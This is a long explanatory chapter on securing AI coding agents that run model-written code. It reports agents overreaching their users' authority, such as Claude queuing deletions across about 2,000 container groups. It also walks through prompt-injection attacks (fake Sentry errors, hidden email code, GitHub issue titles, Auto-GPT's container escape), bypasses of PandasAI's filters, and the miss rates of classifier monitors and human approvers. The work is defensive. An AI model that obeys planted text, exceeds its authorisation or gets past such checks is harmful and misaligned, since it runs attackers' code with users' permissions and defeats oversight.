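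*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the security company Tenet used such keys. An attacker sends Sentry a fake error containing a command, formatted to look like Sentry's own advice for fixing it. When a programmer later asks her coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, and runs the command with her permissions. In Tenet's tests, the command installed a package that Tenet controlled.

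Tenet reported that its attack succeeded in 85% of tests on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the command even when their prompts included an instruction to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the company's fake errors "in controlled testing". It also reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company, so the study was only partly a laboratory demonstration. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* states that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, which would mean that real companies' agents ran code from an outsider, though the outsider was a researcher.

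Tenet's larger figure, 2,388, counts organisations with a usable public key. Some of them may not connect an agent to Sentry, so the figure doesn't measure how many have agents that would run a planted command. Tenet also sells protection for agents, so it benefits from a large number.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one string. Sentry's position makes some sense because genuine and invented reports both come from strangers with the same public key, and an error message can contain almost any text. Sentry could still make it harder to pass off a stranger's text as Sentry's own advice, but an agent might follow the command in that text anyway. The makers of the agents are better placed to stop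 the command from running.

Tenet extended the attack in August 2026, under the name "Ghostjacking". In the Cloudflare version, the planted text arrived through the firewall log, and the analyst's agent changed the company's internet address records so that its web traffic and email went to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since an attack that works 70% of the time would do at least that well in about 15% of such tests. The article also claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to come from how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked, but a company can use either service without giving an agent access to it.

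Tenet used Seer, Sentry's own AI assistant, to make the fake report more convincing. Seer read the report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion, and a coding agent that trusted Seer ran the code. Triedman and colleagues had described the same weakness a year earlier, when the file-reading agent's report made an outsider's text appear to come from another agent in the system.

### An email that ran before the warning

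Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. The security company Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to a Manus user, which anyone who knew the address could have done. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus at first detected the instructions and warned the user.

The researchers then wrote harmless JavaScript in an obscure encoding that is still valid JavaScript. Manus decoded the text, apparently to display the email, by running it on the server where the agent was working. Manus warned the user that the email was suspicious only after the code had run.

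The researchers ran only a basic statement and described no theft of data. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug-bounty programme, and the attack no longer works. Manus processed the email before judging it, so the warning came too late and a better detector would not necessarily have helped. If an agent has to run part of a message to find out what it contains, the sender's code executes before the agent can judge it.

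### Attacks on real victims

The best-documented case with real victims involves Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Whenever someone opened an issue on GitHub, the maintainers' automated job started Claude to sort it, with access to the repository and a wide range of tools. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could make the agent run commands by putting a prompt injection in an issue's title.

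The sorting job did not hold the token Cline used to publish new versions, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the nightly job that did. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) describes how, in Khan's attack, the attacker's commands would fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put doctored ones in their place. The nightly job would load these, run the attacker's code and expose its publishing secrets. The dangerous settings had been in place since 21 December 2025.

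On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Installing this version also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant, without the programmer's consent. It was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Cline released a clean version, revoked the token and changed how it publishes. The harm was slight, because OpenClaw isn't malware and the installation did not start its background service. An attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole keys.

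Nobody has publicly established who did this. Cline's advisory confirms that an intruder used a compromised token, but the evidence that the intruder obtained it through prompt injection is weaker. The Hacker News concludes that the intruder followed Khan's route. Infobae's *Un hacker instala OpenClaw sin permiso en los ordenadores de varios usuarios* (2026) likewise attributes the break-in to the prompt injection flaw and places it after Khan had made the flaw public. The timing makes that likely, but the intruder could have obtained the token in some other way.

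If the accounts are right, the attack had two groups of victims. Cline's maintainers were attacked through an agent that read a stranger's text. The second group was the programmers who installed the new version. An ordinary package manager ran the attacker's code for them, without an agent having to read anything.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes an instruction file that the security company Forever Security found in a Downloads folder. The file was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. Someone outside a laboratory had evidently prepared it for use, but there is no known victim, and the file's discovery doesn't show that Codex ever acted on it.

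Investigators may find it hard to confirm more cases. After an attack like Tenet's, the programmer's computer would show that her agent, using her account, had installed a package while fixing an error at her request. To recognise the attack, an investigator would also need the text the agent had read, and would have to notice the command in it.

Reports of attacks on coding tools also need sorting by how the attacker got in. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in Cursor's marketplace. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, people who installed it may have received a back door. The attacker had altered the software itself, so the attack did not need a model to follow any instructions.

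## Can the code be checked before it runs?

The wholesaler's application passes the model's reply straight to the interpreter, but a developer could put a check between the two. Developers use four kinds of check: lists of forbidden words or functions, restrictions inside the programming language, a second model that judges the code, and a person who approves it. The maintainers of PandasAI, the library for asking questions about data tables, have tried the first three.

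### Lists of forbidden words

The simplest check searches the code for forbidden words. The wholesaler's developer might list the Python functions that start other programs, delete files or open network connections, and refuse any reply that contains one of those names. This takes a few lines of code and catches a model's routine use of system commands, as well as well-known attacks copied without changes. But if she forbids the word "import" to stop code from loading more libraries, the application will also refuse a harmless question about a column named `import_duty`.

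Attackers get past lists of forbidden words because the filter compares characters, while the interpreter executes the code. A Python program can build a function's name from fragments as it runs, so the forbidden word never appears in the text that the filter searches.

The gap is wider with a shell, which rewrites a command before running it. The shell removes quotation marks, replaces variable names with their values, and can insert one command's output into another. A filter that inspects the command as written may therefore approve something different from what runs. Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems, surveyed 11 open-source agents in 2026 and judged 10 vulnerable to attacks that exploit this mismatch, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

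A check can be more accurate if it parses the code as Python does, because it can then distinguish an import statement from a column whose name contains "import". But it still examines the program before it runs, and some of what the program will do may depend on values that don't exist yet.

### Restrictions inside Python

Another approach is to restrict the environment in which the code runs. The application gives the interpreter a reduced set of built-in functions and a short list of libraries that the code may import, and trying to use anything else causes an error. The LoLLMs calculator had restrictions of this kind, as does smolagents' local executor. Because these restrictions apply while the program runs, an attacker gains nothing by disguising the name of an unavailable function.

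However, it is hard to make a function unavailable in Python. Code can inspect almost any object it holds and use it to reach others. From a number, it can reach the number's type and then related types, and from a library, it can reach the modules the library has loaded. Code can usually follow these connections to the functions that the restrictions removed. Python's maintainers once offered a restricted mode, the `rexec` module, but disabled it in 2003 because it had known holes that they could not readily fix.

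### How PandasAI's restrictions failed

NVIDIA dates the first public report of a problem in PandasAI to April 2023. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023), a crafted request could run an attacker's code in versions up to 0.8.0. The maintainers' fix relied on a function meant to recognise attempts to escape the restrictions. Attackers could get past it by changing a single expression in their code, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-39661*. This bypass affected version 0.9.1, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10.

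These repairs also left another way to run code. PandasAI had a feature that made artificial data tables by asking a model for Python and running the result. Averlon's *CVE-2024-23752* describes how an attacker could supply a table containing a plain-English description of the code they wanted to run. This worked in versions up to 1.5.17.

In June 2024 NVIDIA's red team reported further problems in PandasAI, which by then blocked certain imports, looked for escape attempts and had lists of what code could use. The team got past all three defenses, according to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025). The main weakness was that code could reach forbidden libraries through permitted ones that had imported them.

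In one demonstration, NVIDIA's team replaced the language model behind PandasAI with a stand-in that returned the same hostile program whatever the question. They then asked for the top five countries by sales. The program first added an entry to PandasAI's list of permitted features, which it could do because the list was in the same process as the program. It then reached the operating system and opened the computer's calculator.

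The stand-in lets the team test the check separately from the model, which is appropriate if an attacker may have written the model's output, even though a real model might have refused to write that program. The team also attacked the company's internal analytics tool through a real model. To make the model write the hostile code, the team's prompt had to get past an instruction limiting the topics and survive a step that extracted two values from the request.

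Within three weeks, PandasAI's maintainers released a fix that stopped NVIDIA's original example attack. In November, NVIDIA's team sent them a new one that worked despite the fix. The flaw entered the CVE catalogue as CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025, almost two years after the first public report.

The maintainers eventually added a security setting with three levels, "Standard", "Advanced" and "None", and released a sandbox in which developers could run the code. They also introduced an "Advanced Security Agent", which uses a language model to check whether code is safe. NVIDIA expects attackers to get past that check too, and concludes that filtering is useful only as an additional layer. The new options protect developers who know to choose them, but a developer whose scanner finds the flaw may not learn about them from the alert, because GitLab lists versions of PandasAI up to 2.4.2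 as affected and offers no solution.

### Why no check can be complete

No check can correctly sort all programs into safe and harmful, however well it is written, though poorly written checks may be enough to explain PandasAI's history. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to essentially every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

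The argument is short. Suppose someone has written a function `is_safe` that takes any program, always finishes, and correctly predicts whether the program will leave the wholesaler's orders intact. Anyone could then write the following:

```python
def contrary():
    if is_safe(contrary):
        delete_orders()
```

If `is_safe` returns "true" for this program, the program deletes the orders. If it returns "false", the program does nothing. Either answer is wrong, so no such function can exist.

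A real check can avoid the contradiction if it does not have to judge every program correctly. For example, it can refuse every program that it cannot prove harmless, but it will then refuse some harmless ones. Some programs are still easy to judge, such as the single line that adds up revenue by country. But an attacker chooses which program to submit, and can keep looking for one that the check gets wrong.

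In practice, checks usually meet simpler obstacles first. A program can fetch further instructions as it runs, as in Mozilla's demonstration with the DNS record. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on facts that aren't in the code. A program that sends the sales spreadsheet to an attacker and one that sends it to the company's outside accountant could differ only in the address.

### Allowing a few operations instead of forbidding many

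A list of forbidden operations is complete only if it covers every dangerous operation that the code can reach, including those the developer didn't think of and any that a later version of a library adds. A list of allowed operations is easier to check, because the developer only has to make sure that the entries on it are harmless, alone and in combination.

Omissions from the two lists also have different consequences. If she leaves something off the allowed list, an employee's legitimate question fails and the employee complains, whereas an attacker may be the first to notice something missing from the forbidden list.

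PandasAI's allowed lists failed because their entries were too broad. Allowing a whole library means allowing thousands of functions, along with whatever the library has loaded. Users of coding agents make the same mistake when they write rules for commands that may run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

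The wholesaler could allow just five operations: selecting rows, grouping them, adding up a column, sorting, and keeping the first few results. The model would return the names of operations and columns instead of Python, and the application would refuse anything else. Nobody could write `contrary` in this language, because it has no way to call a checker or delete an order. Every request would finish, and the developer could work out in advance what each one might read. Employees could no longer ask questions that these operations can't express, such as a forecast of next year's sales.

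### A second model as judge

A second model can assess what code is for, which matching against a list of words can't do. It may detect a theft written in an unfamiliar way, or flag a harmless-looking deletion that has nothing to do with the user's request. Claude Code's automatic mode, which replaces most approval requests with a model's decision, is an unusually well-documented example.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides whether to permit an agent's actions. Reading files, searching them and editing those inside the project don't need its approval, since the user can review and reverse the edits. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands that the user's own rules don't already allow. Its first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, a second stage reasons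 about the action before making the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate tool scans those contents and adds a warning to the agent's context if they appear to contain an injection.

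Withholding the attacker's original text from the classifier partly answers the objection, based on the low-water-mark rule, that a second model is no more trustworthy than what it reads. But the classifier still receives the proposed commands, and an agent following the attacker's instructions may have written them.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
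|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying to use, but it lets through more of the actions it should block. In an "overreaching" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Because there were only 52 of these, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

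In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

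Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode did not send to the classifier. A damaged file harms the user whether the classifier approved the edit or never received it. The scenarios concerned unclear permissions, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

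In other tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, whose miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic had not seen.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect injections ten times each against coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This result is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it.

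The difference was clearer for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of this review before Anthropic published the results.

### The AI Now Institute's demonstration

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, published an attack on the automatic modes of Claude Code and Codex. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked the agents to review an outside software library for security problems. Text in the library's files led the agents to treat an attacker's program as part of the review, and the modes' automatic check let it run on the user's machine.

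The attack, which ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* calls "Friendly Fire", worked in the standard versions of Claude Code and Codex. Infosecurity Magazine lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. More advanced models sometimes detected inconsistencies in the files but ran the program anyway.

Milanov and Khlaaf informed both companies and offered to help verify the findings, although the work fell outside the companies' disclosure policies.

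Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in this demonstration but resisted all 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs, which used versions of the tools available on 17 July. Claude Code changed slightly between the two tests, so an improvement may explain part of the difference. Trajectory Labs also used different attacks, a fixed set that had worked against an older model, whereas Milanov and Khlaaf designed theirs around a task for which users are likely to trust the agent.

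The AI Now Institute advises against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including its own host. It also advises against this if the agent's output goes unchecked into an automated process or informs decisions about safety or security. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most coding agents for anyone who works on public projects.

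Eljan Mahammadli of the security company Polygraf AI agrees that better training will not remove the weakness. But he told Infosecurity Magazine that the real problem is a design that combines untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, and relies only on a classifier for protection. He thinks developers can still use agents for security work if they keep these three things separate.

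The demonstration supports the institute's warning about automatic approval. But Milanov and Khlaaf attacked only two products, in particular modes, so it doesn't establish the broader claim that every common safeguard will fail. The institute has better grounds for doubting that a human approver would solve the problem.

### A person who approves

When an agent asks for permission to run a command, it normally shows the user the command. The user has information that a filter lacks, such as whether a folder contains the only copy of something. She is also outside the model's context, so she can in principle restore trust in code that an attacker may have influenced. This only works if she reads the command, understands it and is willing to refuse.

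Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, up from 93% in its earlier article on auto mode. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a study in which Anthropic had a research company give coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

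The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But they knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even if careful programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

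A user who reads every command can still miss an attack. In NVIDIA's attack on Cursor, the installation command looked harmless because the hostile code was inside the package. In some attacks, the attacker first persuades the agent, which then presents a dangerous command to the user as the obvious next step.

Users seem to give more thought to larger decisions. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about quality rather than safety. Still, a person is more likely to think carefully about one plan than about the fiftieth command, so it makes sense for developers to save approval requests for actions with serious consequences.

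### Why rare attacks slip through

Even an attentive reviewer has trouble when harmful requests are very rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests and one in 10,000 is harmful, so ten are harmful. A classifier with the error rates that Anthropic measured, 17% for harmful actions and 0.4% for harmless ones, would miss about two of the ten and block about 400 harmless requests.

If *r* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the check blocks, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the chance that a blocked request is really harmful is

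*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Here that chance is 2%, so a reviewer of the blocked requests would see about 48 false alarms for each real attack. The table gives the results for other rates.

| Harmful requests | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
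| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 2% |

The company could reduce the false alarms by making the classifier more permissive, but the classifier would then miss more attacks. The company could also have a person check every blocked request, but after dozens of false alarms, that person is likely to start approving requests by reflex, as Anthropic's testers did.

Without a classifier, the user would have to review all 100,000 requests to find the ten harmful ones. At 100 requests a day, she would see a harmful one about every 100 days. If she caught 13.6% of the harmful requests, as the testers did, she would approve almost nine of the ten.

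Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare these checks. In this example, a user who approves everything without looking is right 99.99% of the time, compared with about 99.6% for the classifier. The user scores higher because almost all requests are harmless, even though she stops no attacks.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of real requests is harmful. The 17% also comes from agents overreaching on their own, and a determined attacker could do better by trying different commands until one got through.

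### What checks are good for

Checks work best against accidents. An agent that misunderstands its task isn't trying to evade them, so their miss rate on past accidents is a reasonable guide to future ones. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

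Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so the mode may not explain the whole difference, but the result agrees with the study of paid testers.

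Checks mainly force attackers to make more attempts. If a check stops 94.3% of attempted data thefts, as Anthropic's did in an artificial test, an attacker who keeps using similar methods needs about 18 times as many attempts. Claude Code also stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long a hijacked agent can keep trying. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the check avoids both limits. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, therefore still recommended using it in isolated environments.

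When the application checks a program, it can also save the program together with the text that led to it, the check's decision and the name of anyone who approved it. If the wholesaler later discovers that someone has used its key, an investigator could search these records for the program that read the key and trace that program back to a customer's note. The application should keep the records where the model's code can't change them, because an attacker who can edit PandasAI's list of permitted features could also edit a log in the same process.

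## What does a sandbox contain, and what does it leave exposed?

A check on model-written code has to predict what the code will do, and some hostile programs will get past it and run. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits the harm they can do by restricting which files, networks and system functions the running code can reach. If the wholesaler's application runs the model's Python in a sandbox that holds no key, the developer doesn't have to work out whether the Python was trying to steal one.

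A sandbox's limits must be enforced from outside the code they restrict. PandasAI's list of permitted features failed this requirement because the model's program could edit it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes a related weakness in checks made by the agent platform, which can inspect a command before it starts but can't control other programs that the command then launches. The operating system can restrict every process in the sandbox, however it started.

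### Five kinds of boundary

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they protect the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A program can calculate on its own, but it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Each request to the kernel is a *system call*. An attacker who uses a flaw in the kernel to take it over can remove any limits the kernel was enforcing.

The lightest kind of sandbox uses the kernel's rules to restrict a process. Linux has Landlock, which limits access to files and network ports, and seccomp, which filters system calls. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that combines the two and, without administrator rights, can confine each command an agent runs. The confined code still uses the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng don't claim to protect against kernel flaws. They recommend small virtual machines for servers that hostile customers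 share.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and other processes. But it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is "a bug in all of them" (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

Google's gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the code and the host's kernel. It handles the code's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker would normally have to compromise gVisor's kernel before attacking the host's.

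Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines called *microVMs*. Each has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate the microVM from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

Pyodide is a version of Python for WebAssembly, a format that browsers can run in a restricted environment. The model's code therefore runs on the user's computer instead of on a server.

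| Sandbox | What the code shares with the host | Cost in speed | Cost in compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | The kernel, and any files the developer allows | About 5 ms to start; no measurable slowdown in a database test | Needs a recent Linux kernel; tools need access to their temporary folders |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | About a quarter of a second to start; 76% of normal speed in the same test | Needs an image with the right packages |
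| gVisor | The kernel, through fewer system calls | None for calculation; some for system calls, files and networking | Can cause trouble for tools that rely on the details of system calls |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware, and the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines | 125 ms to start alone; 0.7 to 1.3 seconds within larger systems | Needs hardware virtualisation and its own system image |
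| Browser (Pyodide) | Nothing on the server | Slow first load | Supports few third-party libraries |

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock and Docker on one workstation, and Wang's company develops Sandlock. The Firecracker figures are older. Jain's *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) repeats claims by Firecracker's developers that it starts in 125 ms and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) measured the longer times when other software managed the virtual machines.

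gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for pure calculation. Its tests of other work mostly use an old and slow way of intercepting system calls, so they probably exaggerate the current cost. In an article that gVisor (2021) published, engineers at the Chinese company Ant reported that, after they had optimised it, 70% of their applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%.

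*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one server with their default settings. It used 28 tests of whether code inside a sandbox could learn details of the host, such as its total memory or the serial numbers of its disks. Daytona, which uses containers, revealed ten details, gVisor revealed two, and the three microVM products each revealed one or none. Such details can help an attacker choose an exploit, but learning them does not by itself let code escape the sandbox. Daytona's result is a poor guide to containers in general, because Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual filter on system calls.

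A sandbox product can have weaknesses even if it uses a strong type of boundary. Arrakis, a microVM product, gave the code inside access to an interface for creating more virtual machines, which gives an attacker more to attack. The self-hosted version of E2B, another microVM product, had not changed its default version of Firecracker for 399 days, so it could have missed security fixes.

Running code in the browser protects the server but may expose the user. Liu and colleagues conclude that this approach fundamentally resolves the remote code execution (RCE) vulnerability; the two protected applications in their study used Pyodide, which runs Python in the browser. Their conclusion holds for the server, but if the hostile request is in a customer's note, the code runs in an innocent employee's browser. Python in Pyodide can normally call the page's JavaScript, so unless the developer isolates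 the code from the page, it could read what the employee sees and send requests from her logged-in account.

### Are sandboxes too heavy or too restrictive?

In 2024 Liu and colleagues wrote that conventional server-side sandboxing "might no longer be practical" for frameworks like LangChain. They argued that sandboxes tend to be large, which makes an application harder to deploy, and that strict limits might stop the framework from working properly. They did not object that sandboxes are ineffective, and their recommendations in the same paper include process isolation, cloud sandboxes such as E2B, and Pyodide.

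For data analysis, most of the delay comes from loading packages. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a gVisor sandbox that needed pandas and two other large packages. When the host had no copy of the sandbox's image, the code waited 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Importing a compiled package already on the disk took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the package loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

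A snapshot helps only if it contains the packages the agent needs, and the agent may not know at the start which those are. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Their system, Readie, therefore keeps 33 snapshots with different combinations of packages, picks the best match for each script, and loads from disk any packages the snapshot lacks. The average delay was 0.77 seconds on scripts similar to those used to plan the snapshots, and 1.86 seconds on scripts from a different source. The snapshots and packages together took up 15 GB, so the complaint about size is still partly valid on a small server. The wholesaler, however, could manage with one snapshot. In one of the paper's examples, a snapshot with pandas and three other common packages is 32 MB.

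They also replayed the code from 1,084 data-analysis tasks that an agent had attempted. Readie reduced the total start-up time from 1.23 hours to 0.14 hours, or from about four seconds per task to half a second. Start-up then took about 4% of the tasks' time in the sandbox. The replay left out the time a user would spend waiting for the model to write the code, so start-up would be an even smaller share of the whole wait. Sivaraman and colleagues were testing their own system, but NVIDIA's red team also says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with that of calling a model.

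The complaint about restrictions has held up better. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of what works inside them. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own product, each passed 19 tests and failed four, while the other three each passed 12. Some of the products are meant for other uses, so a low score doesn't make them bad sandboxes.

How much this matters depends on the task. A coding agent may need to install packages, contact several services and run unfamiliar tools, and each exception weakens the sandbox. The wholesaler's code needs pandas and one file, but no network connection. For an application like that, neither of the 2024 objections is now a good reason to run the code directly on the host.

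### Which attacks NVIDIA's controls stop

Even a perfectly isolated kernel wouldn't protect a key inside the sandbox if the code there can connect to the internet. NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents therefore focuses on what the code can reach. It requires limiting network connections, blocking writes outside the *workspace* (the folder for the agent's current task), and blocking changes to configuration files.

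*Egress control* limits which outside addresses code in a sandbox may connect to. It stops a reverse shell, which has to connect out to the attacker, and stops code from sending stolen files straight to the attacker's server. NVIDIA recommends blocking every connection that isn't on a short list unless the user approves it. It also recommends restricting DNS lookups, because a program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up. With egress control, the reverse shell in Mozilla's demonstration could not have connected, though the DNS lookup might still have worked.

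According to *Tracekit Box*, the usual form of egress control is a list of allowed domains. Anthropic's sandbox software, for example, sends traffic through a proxy that filters it by domain. Such a list can still let data out if an attacker can also use one of the allowed services. An agent allowed to upload code to GitHub could upload the company's keys to an attacker's project there. Sandlock can also restrict which pages a program can request and whether it can send data to them, but most web traffic is encrypted, so the developer has to let Sandlock decrypt it first.

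The ban on writing outside the workspace stops attacks that plant code for another program to run later. Without it, code in a sandbox could put a doctored copy of Python where the user's shell will find it, or change git's settings so that git later sends data to the attacker. The doctored program would then run outside the sandbox with all of the user's permissions. NVIDIA advises companies to block changes to the most sensitive files even when the user approves them.

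Configuration files need separate protection because some of them are inside the workspace. Many coding agents look there for *hooks*, which are commands that run whenever a certain event occurs, and for the commands that start MCP servers. The agent platform often runs these commands outside the sandbox, so code that edits a hook can run its own command on the host. Under NVIDIA's rule, only the user may edit configuration files, and only by hand. The same rule could have stopped the Go library that wrote an AGENTS.md file to mislead Codex, if it had applied to the library as well as the agent.

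A sandbox can also leave out some of an agent's tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw, an agent that runs tools in a WebAssembly environment with access only to the workspace. This sandbox covers only tools the agent calls directly, not those it reaches through an MCP server. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole programming environment in the sandbox, including hooks and the scripts that start MCP servers.

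### How a writable file undid Auto-GPT's container

Auto-GPT, an early agent that normally used GPT-4, ran model-written code in a container, which stopped Liu and colleagues from exploiting it. But in 2023 other researchers found a way to escape one version of the container.

Docker can start a container from instructions in a file named `docker-compose.yml`, which also lists the host folders the container can use. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-37273 Detail*, Auto-GPT versions before 0.4.3 came with a `docker-compose.yml` that gave the container write access to the file itself. Hostile code in the container could rewrite the file, and the next time the user started Auto-GPT, Docker would follow the attacker's instructions and give the code control of the host.

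Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) demonstrates the whole attack. The researchers put their instructions on a web page in text too small to see, then had Auto-GPT visit the page for a harmless task, such as summarizing it. After about a day of refinement, the instructions worked more than 90% of the time on the 2023 version of GPT-4. Auto-GPT normally asked for approval before each command, so the demonstration relied on a trusting user who had approved several steps in advance. After rewriting the file, the code shut Auto-GPT down to give the user a reason to restart it.

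The attack did not need a flaw in Docker or the kernel. Users who followed the official Docker instructions had a different file and were not exposed. But Positive Security thought some people, especially developers, had probably downloaded the project and started it from its main folder.

Auto-GPT versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 had a similar problem when people ran them directly on their own machines. Auto-GPT ran the model's Python in a clean container that did not hold the OpenAI key. But the command for running Python first saved the code to a file, and an attacker could choose a file name that made the command overwrite part of Auto-GPT. The attacker's code would then run on the host the next time Auto-GPT started. Version 0.4.3 fixed both flaws.

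### Secrets, and the failures NVIDIA found in 2026

Keeping a program's keys in environment variables instead of on disk is a reasonable precaution when only the company's own code can read them. For a sandbox that runs model-written code, NVIDIA advises starting with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires. Ideally, these would come from a *credential broker*, a separate service that issues short-lived tokens. An attacker might still steal a token, but it would give them less access, for a shorter time.

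Some products let an agent use a credential without seeing it. *Tracekit Box* describes one such product and states that, as far as its developers know, E2B, Anthropic's software and NVIDIA's OpenShell do not do this as shipped. At the wholesaler, the code the model writes doesn't need credentials. The part of the application that calls the model needs the key, and both can stay outside the sandbox.

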